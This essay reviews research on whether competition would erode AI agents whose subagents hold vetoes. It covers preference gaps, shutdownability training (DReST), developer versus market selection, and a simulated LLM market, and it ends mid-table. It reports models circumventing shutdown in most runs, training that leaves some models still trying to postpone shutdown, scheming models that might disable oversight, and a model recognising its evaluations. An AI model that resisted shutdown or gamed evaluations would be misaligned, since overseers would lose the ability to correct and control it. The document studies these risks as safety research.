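# At what level competitive selection would act on veto-based AI agents

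## Veto-based agents and what selection needs in order to act

A veto-based AI agent is a composite agent made up of several subagents, each with its own ranking of outcomes. It leaves its present situation only when no subagent objects. A decisive agent, by contrast, can rank any two options and act on the ranking without unanimous consent. Researchers in AI safety study veto-based agents because outsiders find them hard to exploit, and because one of the vetoes could protect something people care about, such as the ability to switch the agent off. However, a veto-based agent can stall where a decisive agent would have acted, and if AI systems compete, those that stall may become rare.

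Competitive selection could act on a veto-based agent at three levels. In developer selection, the people who build AI systems keep, train or discard designs by their own criteria. In market selection, products spread or disappear through customers' choices and suppliers' profits. In self-modification, an agent changes its own rules, commitments or preferences, perhaps because it expects to do better without the vetoes. This pressure could have three outcomes for a composite agent. Its subagents might merge, replacing their vetoes with one objective, usually a weighted sum of their utilities. It might split into separate agents, each with a share of the resources. Or it might survive unchanged because a law, contract or other institution protects it from the disadvantage of being slow.

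### The pizza committee

Economists describe a decisive agent by a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent prefers the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit this description if and only if they satisfy four axioms, which the philosopher Elliott Thornley sets out in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). A veto-based agent violates the completeness axiom, which requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

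The standard illustration comes from *Why Subagents?* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth. Two committee members have to share a pizza. One cares only about having pepperoni, and the other only about having mushrooms. The committee accepts a trade only if it leaves neither member worse off. It will trade a plain cheese pizza for one with either topping, and trade that for one with both, but it will never trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one or the reverse.

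This is a preference gap, which Thornley distinguishes from indifference by slightly improving one option. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gets an eleventh. But adding a dollar to a Fabergé egg may not help someone who cannot choose between the egg and a long-lost wedding album. Likewise, if a dollar is added to the mushroom pizza, the committee member who loves pepperoni still votes no, unless the dollar is worth more to that member than the pepperoni.

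One might still try to describe the committee by a utility function that scores pepperoni and mushroom equally. With Wentworth's four pizzas that very nearly works. It fails once the menu is a little richer, as in the example that Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, built around their own tastes:

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
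| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John blocks any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David blocks the reverse, so a utility function would have to give mushroom and anchovy the same number. David blocks any move from anchovy to pepperoni, and John blocks the reverse, so anchovy and pepperoni need the same number too. Mushroom and pepperoni would then be equal. But both members prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so pepperoni needs the higher number, and no utility function can meet all these requirements.

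Many people in AI safety long assumed that an agent without a utility function must be open to a money pump, a series of trades that leaves the agent paying for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson (2022) illustrates this in *Money-Pump Arguments* with an academic who prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. The dean charges $20 for each switch to a preferred contract. After three switches, the academic is back to the original contract and $60 poorer.

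Nobody can use a money pump on John and David, because every trade they accept leaves both at least as well off as before. Even after a hundred trades, neither can be worse off than at the start. A money pump would have to return them to their original pizza with less money. Any committee member who cares about money would be worse off, and so would have vetoed one of the steps.

### How many members a committee needs

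Wentworth's claim extends beyond the pizza example to any agent whose preferences can be drawn as a graph without cycles, with arrows from worse options to better ones. For any such agent, some committee with a unanimity rule has exactly the same preferences. One can find this committee by placing each option as a point in a space with one axis per member, so that a path of arrows leads from one option to another exactly when the second is at least as high on every axis. The smallest number of axes that makes this possible is the graph's order dimension, which is also the size of the smallest committee that could produce the agent's behaviour.

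A decisive agent has order dimension one, meaning it is a committee with a single member. The pizza committee has dimension two. An example with dimension three has three modest options and three good ones. Each good option beats two of the modest ones and has a gap with the third, which is different for each good option. The same pattern with *n* modest and *n* good options needs *n* members. A finite list of options always has a finite dimension, but an infinite list may need infinitely many members.

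Economists had separately reached much the same picture. *Coordinate-free utility theory* (Aryal, 2025) summarises a version in which a family of utility functions replaces the committee, and one option is at least as good as another when every function ranks it at least as high. *Finite multi-utility representable preferences and Pareto orderings* (Candeal) works out when a finite family is enough and ties the answer to order dimension. *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004) extends the result to gambles. It shows that, given a technical condition on the set of prizes, an agent that meets the usual axioms apart from completeness acts like a committee of expected-utility maximisers that decides by unanimity.

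Wentworth's favourite real example of a committee is a financial market. Traders accept a deal only if it does not make them worse off, so each has a veto over their own holdings, and the market as a whole has no preference between distributions of wealth. Markets are the textbook case of a system that outsiders cannot exploit. Wentworth noted that people usually expect a system to be hard to exploit because selection pressure, such as evolution or market competition, has acted on it. In his view, that pressure gives no reason to expect a single utility function, since a committee is equally safe from money pumps.

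### Draining an agent and outdoing it

Safety from money pumps is a modest achievement, since even an agent that refused every trade would have it. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) therefore distinguishes unexploitable agents from opportunistic ones. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences can never force it into a sure loss. It is opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss and never passes up a sure gain. John and David are unexploitable but not opportunistic.

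Suppose they hold a mushroom pizza and meet a dealer who will swap mushroom for anchovy, and later anchovy for pepperoni, but who will not make the exchange in one step. Both would gain from going all the way, John from 2 to 3 and David from 1 to 2. John vetoes the swap for anchovy, because it would take him down to 1. Had he let it through, David would have vetoed the swap for pepperoni, which would take him from 3 to 2. So they keep the mushroom. A decisive agent that ranks the toppings sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese makes both swaps and ends up with a pizza that John and David would each have preferred to their own. If decisive agents have an edge in competition, it lies in gains of this kind. (Wentworth and Lorell go on to argue that the two would contract away their vetoes to get them.)

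The trouble comes from voting on each trade separately, since both members would approve the whole route if they voted on it at once. Thornley and Petersen each propose rules along these lines for agents with preference gaps. Under Thornley's rule, the agent never settles for an option that it ranks below one it turned down earlier. Under Petersen's, the agent compares entire plans and follows one that no other acceptable plan beats. Petersen proves that this makes an agent both unexploitable and opportunistic, even when it is uncertain what will happen. Thornley's defence assumes that the agent knows which trades are coming and can reason backwards from the last one. John could not have known that anchovy led to pepperoni unless the dealer told him, though a decisive agent that happened to rank anchovy above mushroom would have gained without knowing.

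Gustafsson does not accept that planning protects an agent from exploitation. He holds that a choice should depend only on what the agent can still reach, so an option it turned down yesterday is a sunk cost today. An agent that follows this principle cannot rely on itself to choose well across a preference gap later. Gustafsson uses that weakness to build a four-step scheme in which the agent foresees that its own later choices might cost it more, so it pays a little at the outset for something it could have kept for free. A committee that simply votes on each trade never enters the scheme, because the initial payment makes at least one member worse off. The planning agent is exposed, but only if Gustafsson is right that past options should not count. Thornley's rule makes them count, and there seems to be no reason an engineer could not build an agent that follows it.

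For competition, whether preference gaps are irrational matters less than how often they lead to worse outcomes. A decisive agent has the largest advantage over a veto-based agent where good outcomes often require first taking a step that some subagent dislikes, and where no one can foresee those outcomes. The advantage shrinks where such steps are rarely needed, or where the veto-based agent can foresee where they lead and vote on whole plans.

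### Lewontin's conditions

A handicap alone does not make a trait rare. *The Units of Selection* (1970), by the geneticist Richard Lewontin, reduces Darwin's argument to three conditions. A population changes as long as individuals differ, the differences affect how well individuals survive and reproduce, and fitness is inherited, meaning that parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to later generations.

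He stressed how little selection requires. Traits can be inherited through genes, other parts of the cell or culture. Resources don't have to be scarce either. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use will still shift in proportion if one divides faster. The conditions apply to molecules and ecosystems, and there is no obvious reason they should not apply to software.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith refined the account in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007), pointing out that offspring must inherit the trait, not the parents' success. If tall individuals have more children and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height brings no advantage from then on. He also thought the distinction between natural and artificial selection had no theoretical importance within biology, so a developer who deliberately picks one design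 over another counts as a selective force like any other.

One of his examples shows how speed can affect selection. Two types of organism both reproduce by splitting in two, type A after one day and type B after two. Every individual leaves exactly two offspring, yet A grows by a factor of 2 per day and B by a factor of about 1.41, so from equal numbers A will outnumber B by 32 to 1 after ten days. Decisive agents would not necessarily outgrow veto-based ones in the same way, because an agent that decides slowly may still multiply quickly. Stalling puts veto-based agents at a disadvantage only to the extent that it reduces the number of copies somebody makes of them.

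Who makes the copies, and what they copy, differs from level to level. Philosophers of biology describe this with David Hull's distinction between the interactor, which succeeds or fails, and the replicator, whose copies spread. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* discusses this distinction.

Designs vary in how an agent reaches its choices. One prototype may add everything up into a single score, while another lets several evaluators block an action. A design succeeds by doing well on its developer's tests, and it is copied when the next model starts from its code, training recipe or weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training). Later models inherit a veto built into any of these, but a veto that engineers add after training carries over only if they add it again.

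A product succeeds by winning customers and revenue, and its supplier can copy it almost perfectly because each new customer runs another instance of the same weights. Rivals can copy only what they can observe. Buyers notice when an agent is slow or asks permission, but it is much harder to tell from outside whether several subagents inside it had to agree. Rivals may therefore copy a product's price and manner without copying its decision rule.

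The running agent fits Lewontin's scheme worst, because an agent that deletes a veto from its own rules is a single changing agent and not a population. Selection would begin if the agent launched modified copies of itself and the more successful ones went on to launch more. Shutting down the weaker copies would not be enough, because Godfrey-Smith treats culling without reproduction as only part of evolution by natural selection. Vetoes could therefore disappear at this level through deliberation, without selection, and the case for expecting that has to rest on what an agent would want. Wentworth and Lorell say little about these differences. They suggest that a designer, evolution, or the training procedure that adjusts a network's weights step by step might optimise the agent's preferences beforehand. Their argument may hold for one of these but not for another.

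Selection at different levels can also act in opposite directions. Lewontin describes a red mutant of the mould *Aspergillus* in which an abnormal particle outbreeds the normal one inside the cell. But a mould with only the abnormal particle dies, and the two pressures balance at a stable mixture. A veto could face similarly opposed pressures if customers paid extra for a cautious agent that did poorly on its developer's speed tests. Biologists use the Price equation to divide the total change between the levels.

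### Vetoes inside a model, in a team and in human hands

The pizza committee models choices that several quite different machines could make, so evidence about one machine may not hold for the others.

A veto can lie within a single model. Several proposals for agents that people can safely switch off depend on preference gaps. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) names such gaps in its title as a requirement of safety. In Thornley's proposal, the agent has preference gaps between courses of events in which it shuts down at different times, which is meant to leave it with no reason to spend effort on its off switch. Such a model may contain no separate members. Petersen notes that assembling a group out of subagents is different from building one agent whose preferences happen to be incomplete. This difference affects what happens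 to the veto, because merging by contract requires parties who can bargain. It also affects inheritance, because a gap in the weights is copied along with them.

In teams of models, software engineers use the word "subagent" for a separate agent that a main agent can call on, with its own instructions, tools and working memory. *Building an internal agent* recommends subagents for keeping long files out of the main agent's memory and for doing several jobs at once. Neither use involves a veto, and subagents that work in parallel make a system faster. A team becomes veto-based when its program requires, for example, a reviewing model to approve each action. An operator can easily see that veto and can remove it in an afternoon by deleting the reviewer, without changing any model's weights. Selection can also act on the members one at a time, for example by replacing a strict reviewer with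 a lenient one while the rest of the team keeps running.

A human who must approve an agent's actions beforehand is a subagent only in a loose sense, and is likely to be much slower than any software member of a committee. The power to stop an agent already at work is a weaker form of the same veto, because the agent continues unless the person intervenes. Both forms depend on the agent's cooperation, unlike a vote inside the decision procedure. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) reviews an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, circumvented the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to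 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the resistance disappeared in three leading models once the instructions explained how to shut down. Thorstad concludes that the evidence for stubborn resistance is weak, and that some of the technical remedies reduce performance considerably. These experiments tested whether models respect someone else's veto, so they provide little evidence about how a model would treat a preference gap of its own.

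## The case that developers do the selecting

On this view, the traits of AI agents depend on what developers want, much as the traits of livestock depend on what farmers want. Developers decide which systems to train, copy and release. A model has successors only if somebody builds on it, so the traits that spread are the ones developers like.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich make this case in *The Selfish Machine?*, a reply to Dan Hendrycks, who argued that natural selection will make AI systems selfish. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions, but they point out that dog breeding does too, and many breeds are gentle and obedient. Breeders kill aggressive dogs or stop them from mating, so a trait that might have helped a wild animal makes a domestic one unlikely to reproduce.

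### Guided and blind selection

Lewontin's conditions are easy to meet, and Godfrey-Smith later proposed a way to describe how far a process exceeds them. In a 2009 book, he placed populations in a space whose dimensions include how faithfully offspring copy their parents, whether some parts of the organism specialise in reproduction, whether small changes in an organism make only small changes to its fitness, and how much success depends on the organism's own traits rather than luck. Most animals and plants score high on all of these. Most computer viruses are marginal because they multiply at different rates but do not mutate.

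Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development is also far from the standard case of natural selection. Companies borrow ideas from one another, so a new model can inherit from many lineages at once. Engineers also replace whole components at once, whereas organisms mostly change in small steps. Boudry and Friederich think the most important factor is how far intelligent agents direct the process, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett had already explored for human culture. Foresight can guide which variants appear and which ones spread. They think its influence on spread matters more, because a breeder would still decide which variants to keep even if every one arose at random.

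In *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, Spiro (2026) tries to measure the effect of foresight using 935 published ablation experiments, in which researchers remove or alter one part of a model and measure the change in performance. Removing a whole component made the model worse in 68% of cases and better in 13%. In the organisms Spiro used for comparison, only 1% to 6% of mutations were beneficial, and he attributes the difference to researchers trying changes they already think promising. The 13% figure is fragile, because none of the 140 experiments in the hand-picked part of the collection was beneficial, against 15.3% of those that a language model extracted from papers. Still, a developer would use ablation to learn how much a veto lowers performance, by removing it and seeing whether the scores go up.

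For Boudry and Friederich, a population is domesticated if humans control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. AI systems fit the definition more clearly, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models and making altered copies of itself. If AI systems did begin to copy themselves without supervision, they would have gone feral, and Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this would be dangerous. They are less worried about blind selection among AI systems that design their own successors, because a designer with foresight still guides the process, though the selection criteria might no longer be human ones.

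Domesticated does not mean safe, as some fighting dogs show. An army could breed lethal AI weapons while keeping full control of their reproduction.

Boudry and Friederich are writing about selfishness, so applying their argument to vetoes is an inference. If developers select agents the way breeders select animals, a veto does not have to make an agent more successful in general. It survives if developers want it enough to accept its drawbacks, and it disappears if they find it a nuisance, even if they have no competitors. The inference is weaker than the original argument in one respect, because almost any developer has reason to reject an agent that puts its own survival ahead of the customer's interests, but many would have mixed feelings about an agent that is safe and slow.

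### What training does to a veto

Developers choose a reward, and reinforcement learning makes whatever behaviour earns that reward more likely. They seldom pick a model's traits one by one. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) describes this training as selection among "cognitive patterns", computations inside the AI that affect what it does. A pattern has influence to the extent that the AI would act differently without it. It gains influence when the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it.

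They draw the process as a graph of causes and effects, using a coding agent as the example. The agent's actions determine how many tests its code passes and what score it gets from a reward model, a second AI system that grades the work. The reward is the sum of the two. The higher the reward, the more training strengthens the patterns behind those actions, which gives them more influence once the company deploys the agent. That influence has further effects, such as more power for the agent in the long run. To predict whether a pattern will last, one works out which actions it leads to, then follows the arrows to see how much those actions increase the pattern's influence in deployment.

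In this simple graph, three sorts of motivation do equally well. Fitness-seekers want reward, or something close to it. Schemers want something that influence in deployment would help them get, such as long-term power, and they earn reward as a means to it. "Kludges" are patchworks of narrow drives that together earn as much reward. Mallen later clarified that the distinction matters because the three behave alike in training but can behave very differently in deployment, where a schemer might disable oversight and a kludge might carry on much as before.

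Training strengthens or weakens a veto depending on how much reward the agent earns with the block compared with what it would have earned otherwise. Nothing in the graph rewards the blocking itself. Suppose a veto stops a coding agent from rewriting the tests that its code fails. If the agent passes eight tests with the veto and ten without, training will weaken the veto. If the veto instead stops the agent from deleting files that the tests need, the agent scores higher with it, and training will strengthen it. Reward neither strengthens nor weakens a veto on something that never comes up in training.

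A veto on resisting shutdown could easily be of that last kind. Whether it survived would then depend on what Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors, which are all the influences on a model's patterns apart from selection on behaviour. A model may keep habits it picked up from human text before reinforcement learning began. But training may also favour simpler solutions, and a model is simpler without machinery for situations that never arise.

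A veto that lowers an AI's reward can also last, if training never reveals the loss. Mallen and Shlegeris give the example of an AI that gets caught and penalised a few times early on for a certain way of cheating. It may never try it again, even though a subtler version would have earned more reward, and without further attempts training can't weaken the veto.

After training, developers test the model, decide whether to release it, and change the training if they dislike the results. This stage is the closest to livestock breeding, and developers can use it to reject behavior that the reward favored. For instance, they can offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. A model that pursues only reward will accept, which lets developers detect it. A veto that was a slight handicap in training could be an advantage here, if developers test for it.

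Mallen and Shlegeris present the model as a simplification. In the later clarification, Mallen said the most important thing it leaves out is the AI's reflection on its own motives, which might be their main cause. Mallen also expects motives to keep changing during deployment as AI systems gain memory and communicate more with one another. Developers would then have less control than the graph implies.

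### Training a preference gap on purpose

If training weakens vetoes that reduce reward, a developer can change what earns reward. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) did this in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* for the preference gaps in Thornley's shutdown proposal. Under that proposal, an agent should have no preference between different shutdown times, but should prefer better results to worse ones when the shutdown time is the same. The paper counts an agent as preferring an option if it always chooses it, and as lacking a preference if it chooses at random. The researchers therefore set out to train agents that pick a shutdown time at random and then do as well as they can before it.

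The agents move around a small grid with walls and with coins worth 1, 2 and 3. A run lasts four moves unless the agent steps on a button that adds four more. The most valuable coin it can reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long run. An ordinary agent therefore learns to step on the button almost every time.

The new reward rule is called DReST, for "Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories". The agent plays the same grid 64 times in a row with no memory of earlier runs. In run number i, a coin of value c earns

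reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here a is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could have collected at the length it chose. The researchers set λ to 0.9. Dividing by m gives the best result at each length the same value, and the power of λ discourages repetition. After two long runs, the agent's reward is multiplied by 0.9 if it makes a third and by about 1.11 if it switches to a short one. The agent cannot remember its earlier runs, so it cannot alternate between lengths, and its best option is to choose at random. Thornley and colleagues prove that any strategy that maximises the total reward chooses every length equally often and collects as much as possible at each.

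Agents might choose at random only because the rule makes both lengths equally rewarding, which would suggest indifference more than a gap. To check this, the researchers stopped dividing by m in another grid and varied the value of one coin while keeping the other at 1. For every value from 0.1 to 10, the agents still chose the more common length no more than about 89% of the time. This shows that the randomness did not depend on the rewards being precisely balanced, though it is not quite the eleventh-dollar test, because a separate group of agents trained on each value.

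Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, moved from simple lookup tables to neural networks. They trained the networks with two common algorithms, PPO and A2C, on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones. They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B. In a test where it could gain reward by influencing a human overseer at the expense of oversight, it did so 47% of the time, compared with 91% for a model with ordinary training. A revised version of the paper used two larger language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and written tasks. In one task, the model writes a policy memo, which can score up to 7 in the default time or up to 10 if the model requests more time.

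The table compares agents with and without DReST training. Neutrality is 0 if an agent always chooses the same length and 1 if it splits its choices evenly between two lengths. Usefulness is the share of the available value that the agent collects, given the length it chose.

| Agent | Source | Neutrality without → with | Usefulness without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table, one grid | Thornley and colleagues | 0.20 → 0.99 | 0.94 → 0.90 |
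| PPO, new grids | Cullen and colleagues | 0.00 → 0.75 | 0.67 → 0.74 |
| A2C, new grids | Cullen and colleagues | 0.00 → 0.77 | 0.64 → 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B, new tasks | *Towards Shutdownable Agents* | 0.01 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, new tasks | *Towards Shutdownable Agents* | 0.71 → 1.00 | 0.94 → 1.00 |

The neural networks trained with DReST did worse than ordinary networks on the training grids but better on the new grids. The researchers suspect that choosing at random kept the DReST networks from memorising the training grids.

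A harder test was whether the language models would accept a lower score on their work to postpone shutdown, a choice the training prompts had not covered. In one prompt, a model drafting a mayor's speech has a 60% chance of an early shutdown, when its draft would score 4, and a 40% chance of a late one, when it would score 9. It can make an effort to cut the chance of early shutdown to 30%, but this takes a point off the draft in either case. Making the effort raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5, so a decisive agent that cared only about the score would do it. After DReST training, Qwen's average probability of making such an effort fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23. Before training, it was the most likely choice on more than half of the prompts for both models, and afterwards it almost never was. The training carried over to this new kind of choice, but an agent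 that still tries to postpone shutdown with probability 0.30 is not reliable.

These results show that developers can train preference gaps into small models. They are weaker evidence about how much performance is lost, because the usefulness score takes the length as given. On the memo prompt, a model with perfect usefulness averages 8.5 if it picks its length at random and 10 if it always requests more time. Thorstad calls this kind of lost performance a "safety tax" and considers it high. Thornley replies that a deployed agent can seldom fix its own shutdown time. It chooses among gambles instead, and there it should act like an agent that maximises its expected score while taking the chances of shutdown as given. If so, developers lose performance mainly where they would have wanted the agent to secure more time for itself. Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested this.

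### Breeders who have to sell

Developers also compete for customers, which limits what they can select for. If customers leave cautious agents for faster ones, developers may remove vetoes they would rather have kept.

Boudry and Friederich reply that competition does not determine what people compete on. Airlines compete hard, and flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety, regulators insist on it and failures are expensive. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security lapses, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. In the early years of nuclear power, some critics predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would weaken safety standards, but nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, even counting the accidents.

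Both cases show that a competitive industry can keep an expensive safety feature, but they depend on conditions that AI may not meet. Reactor regulators can look for specific faults, such as a loss of coolant, while Boudry and Friederich concede that general-purpose AI is harder to regulate because it can go wrong in many more ways. Airline passengers also benefit directly from a safe flight, whereas much of the benefit of an agent that accepts shutdown may go to people who never bought it. Some analysts also think that safety rules became strict enough to hold the nuclear industry back. Vetoes could likewise become standard in a type of agent that few companies build.

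Developers choose what to build, but competition limits which designs are commercially viable. They have the most freedom when a veto makes an agent only slightly less competitive, so it matters whether Thornley or Thorstad is right about how much a preference gap disadvantages an agent.

### Selecting on behaviour

Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that breeders can act "only on external and visible characters". Developers are in much the same position when they score a model's answers. If they want a veto, they may get a model that merely behaves as though it had one while they are observing it.

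In the language-model experiments, for example, Qwen and Llama had almost identical scores for neutrality and usefulness after DReST training with the same reward rule. Both models then got the chance to influence shutdown in cases where doing so would improve the result no matter when shutdown came. Qwen tended to accept, but Llama was reluctant, although it had no reason to refuse.

Breeders produced docile dogs long before anyone knew what a gene was, and Boudry and Friederich conclude that ignorance of the mechanism does not make selection blind. This ignorance does make mistakes more likely, and breeders have sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accident. The researchers found Llama's mistake by running more tests, and a developer could then adjust the training.

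More tests help less when a model can tell it is being tested. Mallen and Shlegeris warn that developers who keep training against their own evaluations may teach a model to recognise them, and they think this happened to some extent with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A scheming model would also try to pass, since it wants the developer to deploy it. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI must already be selfish to have a selfish motive to hide, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. That is a fair reply to the claim that evolution will make AI selfish, but it does not help a developer tell a real veto from an imitation.

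Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that developers could select on a model's internal computations, which would be harder for the model to disguise, though they doubt that current methods are robust enough to shape a model's motives. Disguise is hardly a problem when a veto is written into the code around a model, because engineers can read the code. Developers therefore have the strongest control over vetoes in a team's program and the weakest over preference gaps in a model's weights.

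## The case that markets do the selecting

Developers choose which agents to offer, and customers choose which of those to buy. The suppliers of popular agents make money and expand, and their rivals copy them. If agents with vetoes earn less than agents without them, they will become rarer, even if every developer would have liked to keep them.

### Profit without intention

The economist Armen Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that competition can fill an industry with well-adapted firms even if nobody in it knows how to maximise profit. Firms that make a profit survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever reasoning led to the result. A firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, just as someone wins a race even if all the runners loaf.

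Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Before long, only the travellers on that road are still moving. If the petrol moves to another road, the traffic appears there instead, although no traveller has changed course.

His wage example is closer to business. Suppose wages rise and every employer tells a researcher that he won't change his workforce. Firms that already used little labour now have lower costs than the rest, so more of them survive, and the average firm ends up with fewer workers per unit of capital. Similarly, if computing became more expensive, every developer could truthfully say that it had kept its vetoes, while the average agent in use had fewer.

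In Alchian's account, imitation plays the role of inheritance. Firms copy whatever the successful ones seem to have in common, and they sometimes innovate by accident because they copy badly. Rivals who copy a product this way could easily leave out a veto they can't see.

Alchian also warned against reading too much into survival. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, with each pair stopping when it is back to even. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, purely by luck. A company that has lasted a century may also have survived by chance, and one successful agent without vetoes would be very weak evidence that vetoes lose in competition. Competition can also select only from what somebody has tried, so the market can't favour a fast agent with a well-designed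 veto if no company sells one.

### The advantage of having more options

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the paper that Boudry and Friederich set out to answer, Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between armed forces to shape AI in this way. He imagines users giving their agents goals along with side-constraints, such as "don't break the law". Less responsible companies choose a weaker constraint, such as "don't get caught breaking the law". The agent with the weaker constraint has all the options the other has, plus some extra ones. It may rarely use them, but it will do better whenever one of them is useful. Companies that insist on strong constraints then become less competitive than those that don't.

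A veto is a constraint of this kind, so the argument applies to it. The argument is incomplete, though, because more options are an advantage to an agent only if it can judge when to use them and nobody treats it differently for having them. A customer might pay more for an agent that can't empty the company's bank account, and in that case the constraint helps to sell it.

Hendrycks also describes how a human veto could disappear. At first, people check an AI's output carefully. After they go months or years without correcting anything, the company drops the checks to save money. But a check against rare disasters looks useless most of the time. If one action in 10,000 is disastrous, a person who reviews 20 actions a day will take about 500 days on average to catch the first one. A manager who reviews the budget every year could easily cut the job before then.

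Some of the selection he describes needs no decision about safety. A company is likely to keep an AI system longer if its daily work depends so much on the system that switching it off would be a nuisance, whether or not the system wants to stay in use. Products can also spread because they merely appear useful, for instance by telling customers what they want to hear.

Hendrycks cites the history of the field as evidence that competition already erodes safety. IBM's chess program Deep Blue followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Later systems learned their own rules from data and became much more capable but much harder to understand. Developers accepted that loss of transparency for an enormous gain in performance, so the history is weaker evidence of what they would give up for an agent that is a few per cent faster.

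### Machines that build machines

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) puts a similar worry into an economic model. The economy has machines, a fixed supply of electricity, and a consumption good that people want. Each firm runs one machine, and production uses up the machine. The firm decides how much electricity the machine gets, so people can always unplug it. The machine's software determines what it makes. The first *h* units of output go into new machines and the rest into consumption goods, and the software copies itself onto every new machine.

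People do best when *h* is 1, meaning each machine builds one replacement and then makes goods. But copying errors sometimes produce a machine that has a slightly higher *h* and builds more than one copy of itself. Whether this type of machine takes over depends on what buyers can see.

If buyers can read the software perfectly, the market can contain the problem. Machines with different software then sell at different prices, and in one stable equilibrium those with *h* above 1 are worthless. A firm would lose money by running one of these machines, because too much of its output would be machines that nobody will pay for, so the firm cuts the electricity and that line of machines dies out.

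If buyers can't tell the machines apart, every machine sells for the same price and gets the same amount of electricity. Machines that build extra copies of themselves then spread, and the only stable outcome is an economy that makes only machines, leaving people with no consumption goods.

The surprising case lies in between. Buyers now see a noisy measurement of how many machines each firm produced. The error is never larger than some amount *a*, and large errors become vanishingly rare as they approach that limit. Ely and Szentes assume the worst for the mutant, which is that it loses all its offspring whenever the measurement is higher than a normal machine could have produced. Its growth per generation is then at least

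h × G(1 + a − h)

where G(x) is the probability that the error is no greater than x. For a normal machine, this equals 1. Raising *h* slightly increases the first factor in proportion, while the risk of detection starts from zero and at first rises much more slowly.

Suppose the errors range up to 0.1 in either direction and become steadily rarer towards both ends. Buyers would catch a machine with *h* = 1.05 about 12.5% of the time, and in the worst case its line would shrink by 8% a generation. But they would catch a machine with *h* = 1.01 only 0.5% of the time, and its line would grow by at least 0.5% a generation, doubling within about 140 generations. Ely and Szentes prove that the outcome with no consumption is the only stable one as long as the measurement has some error, however small.

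The proof depends on how the errors are distributed as well as their size, because a sharp threshold can stop small deviations that a gradual one lets through. If errors up to 0.1 were all equally likely, buyers would catch the machine with *h* = 1.01 about 5% of the time. If they scrapped its offspring whenever they caught it, its line would shrink by about 4% a generation.

The model also assumes that machines copy themselves and that people can't edit the software, a situation Boudry and Friederich call feral. Today, suppliers decide which agents to copy, so as a forecast the model applies to a world that may never exist. Its lesson about prices is more general and probably applies to vetoes. Suppose a supplier programs a reviewing model to skip one action in a hundred. The supplier immediately saves about 1% of the reviewing cost, and customers may never notice the few additional mistakes.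 The next supplier can skip two in a hundred. Through a series of such small cuts, customers might end up with an agent that has no reviewer, even though they would have refused one at the start.

### Twenty agents and a price on tokens

Models like this one can show that selection is possible, but not that real AI agents respond to it. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) therefore tested this in a small simulated market in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Each run began with 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. All the agents used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. In each round, every agent got the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

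Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting any answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer and let them write as much as they liked. The other charged one unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) that the agent produced, and had no penalty for mistakes. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt, and the researchers replaced it with a new one. The new agent's prompt was an altered copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. The same language model altered the prompt, and was told only to rewrite it with variation.

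Neither the agents nor the model rewriting the prompts had access to the payment rule. The agents also had no memory and got no feedback, so, much like Alchian's travellers, they couldn't plan for the market or learn from it.

A neutral condition had no payments or bankruptcies. In each round the researchers removed two agents at random and replaced them with altered copies of randomly chosen agents. This condition shows how prompts drift without selection. They ran each condition ten times.

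| Condition | Accuracy, first → last round | Tokens per answer, first → last round |
|---|---|---|
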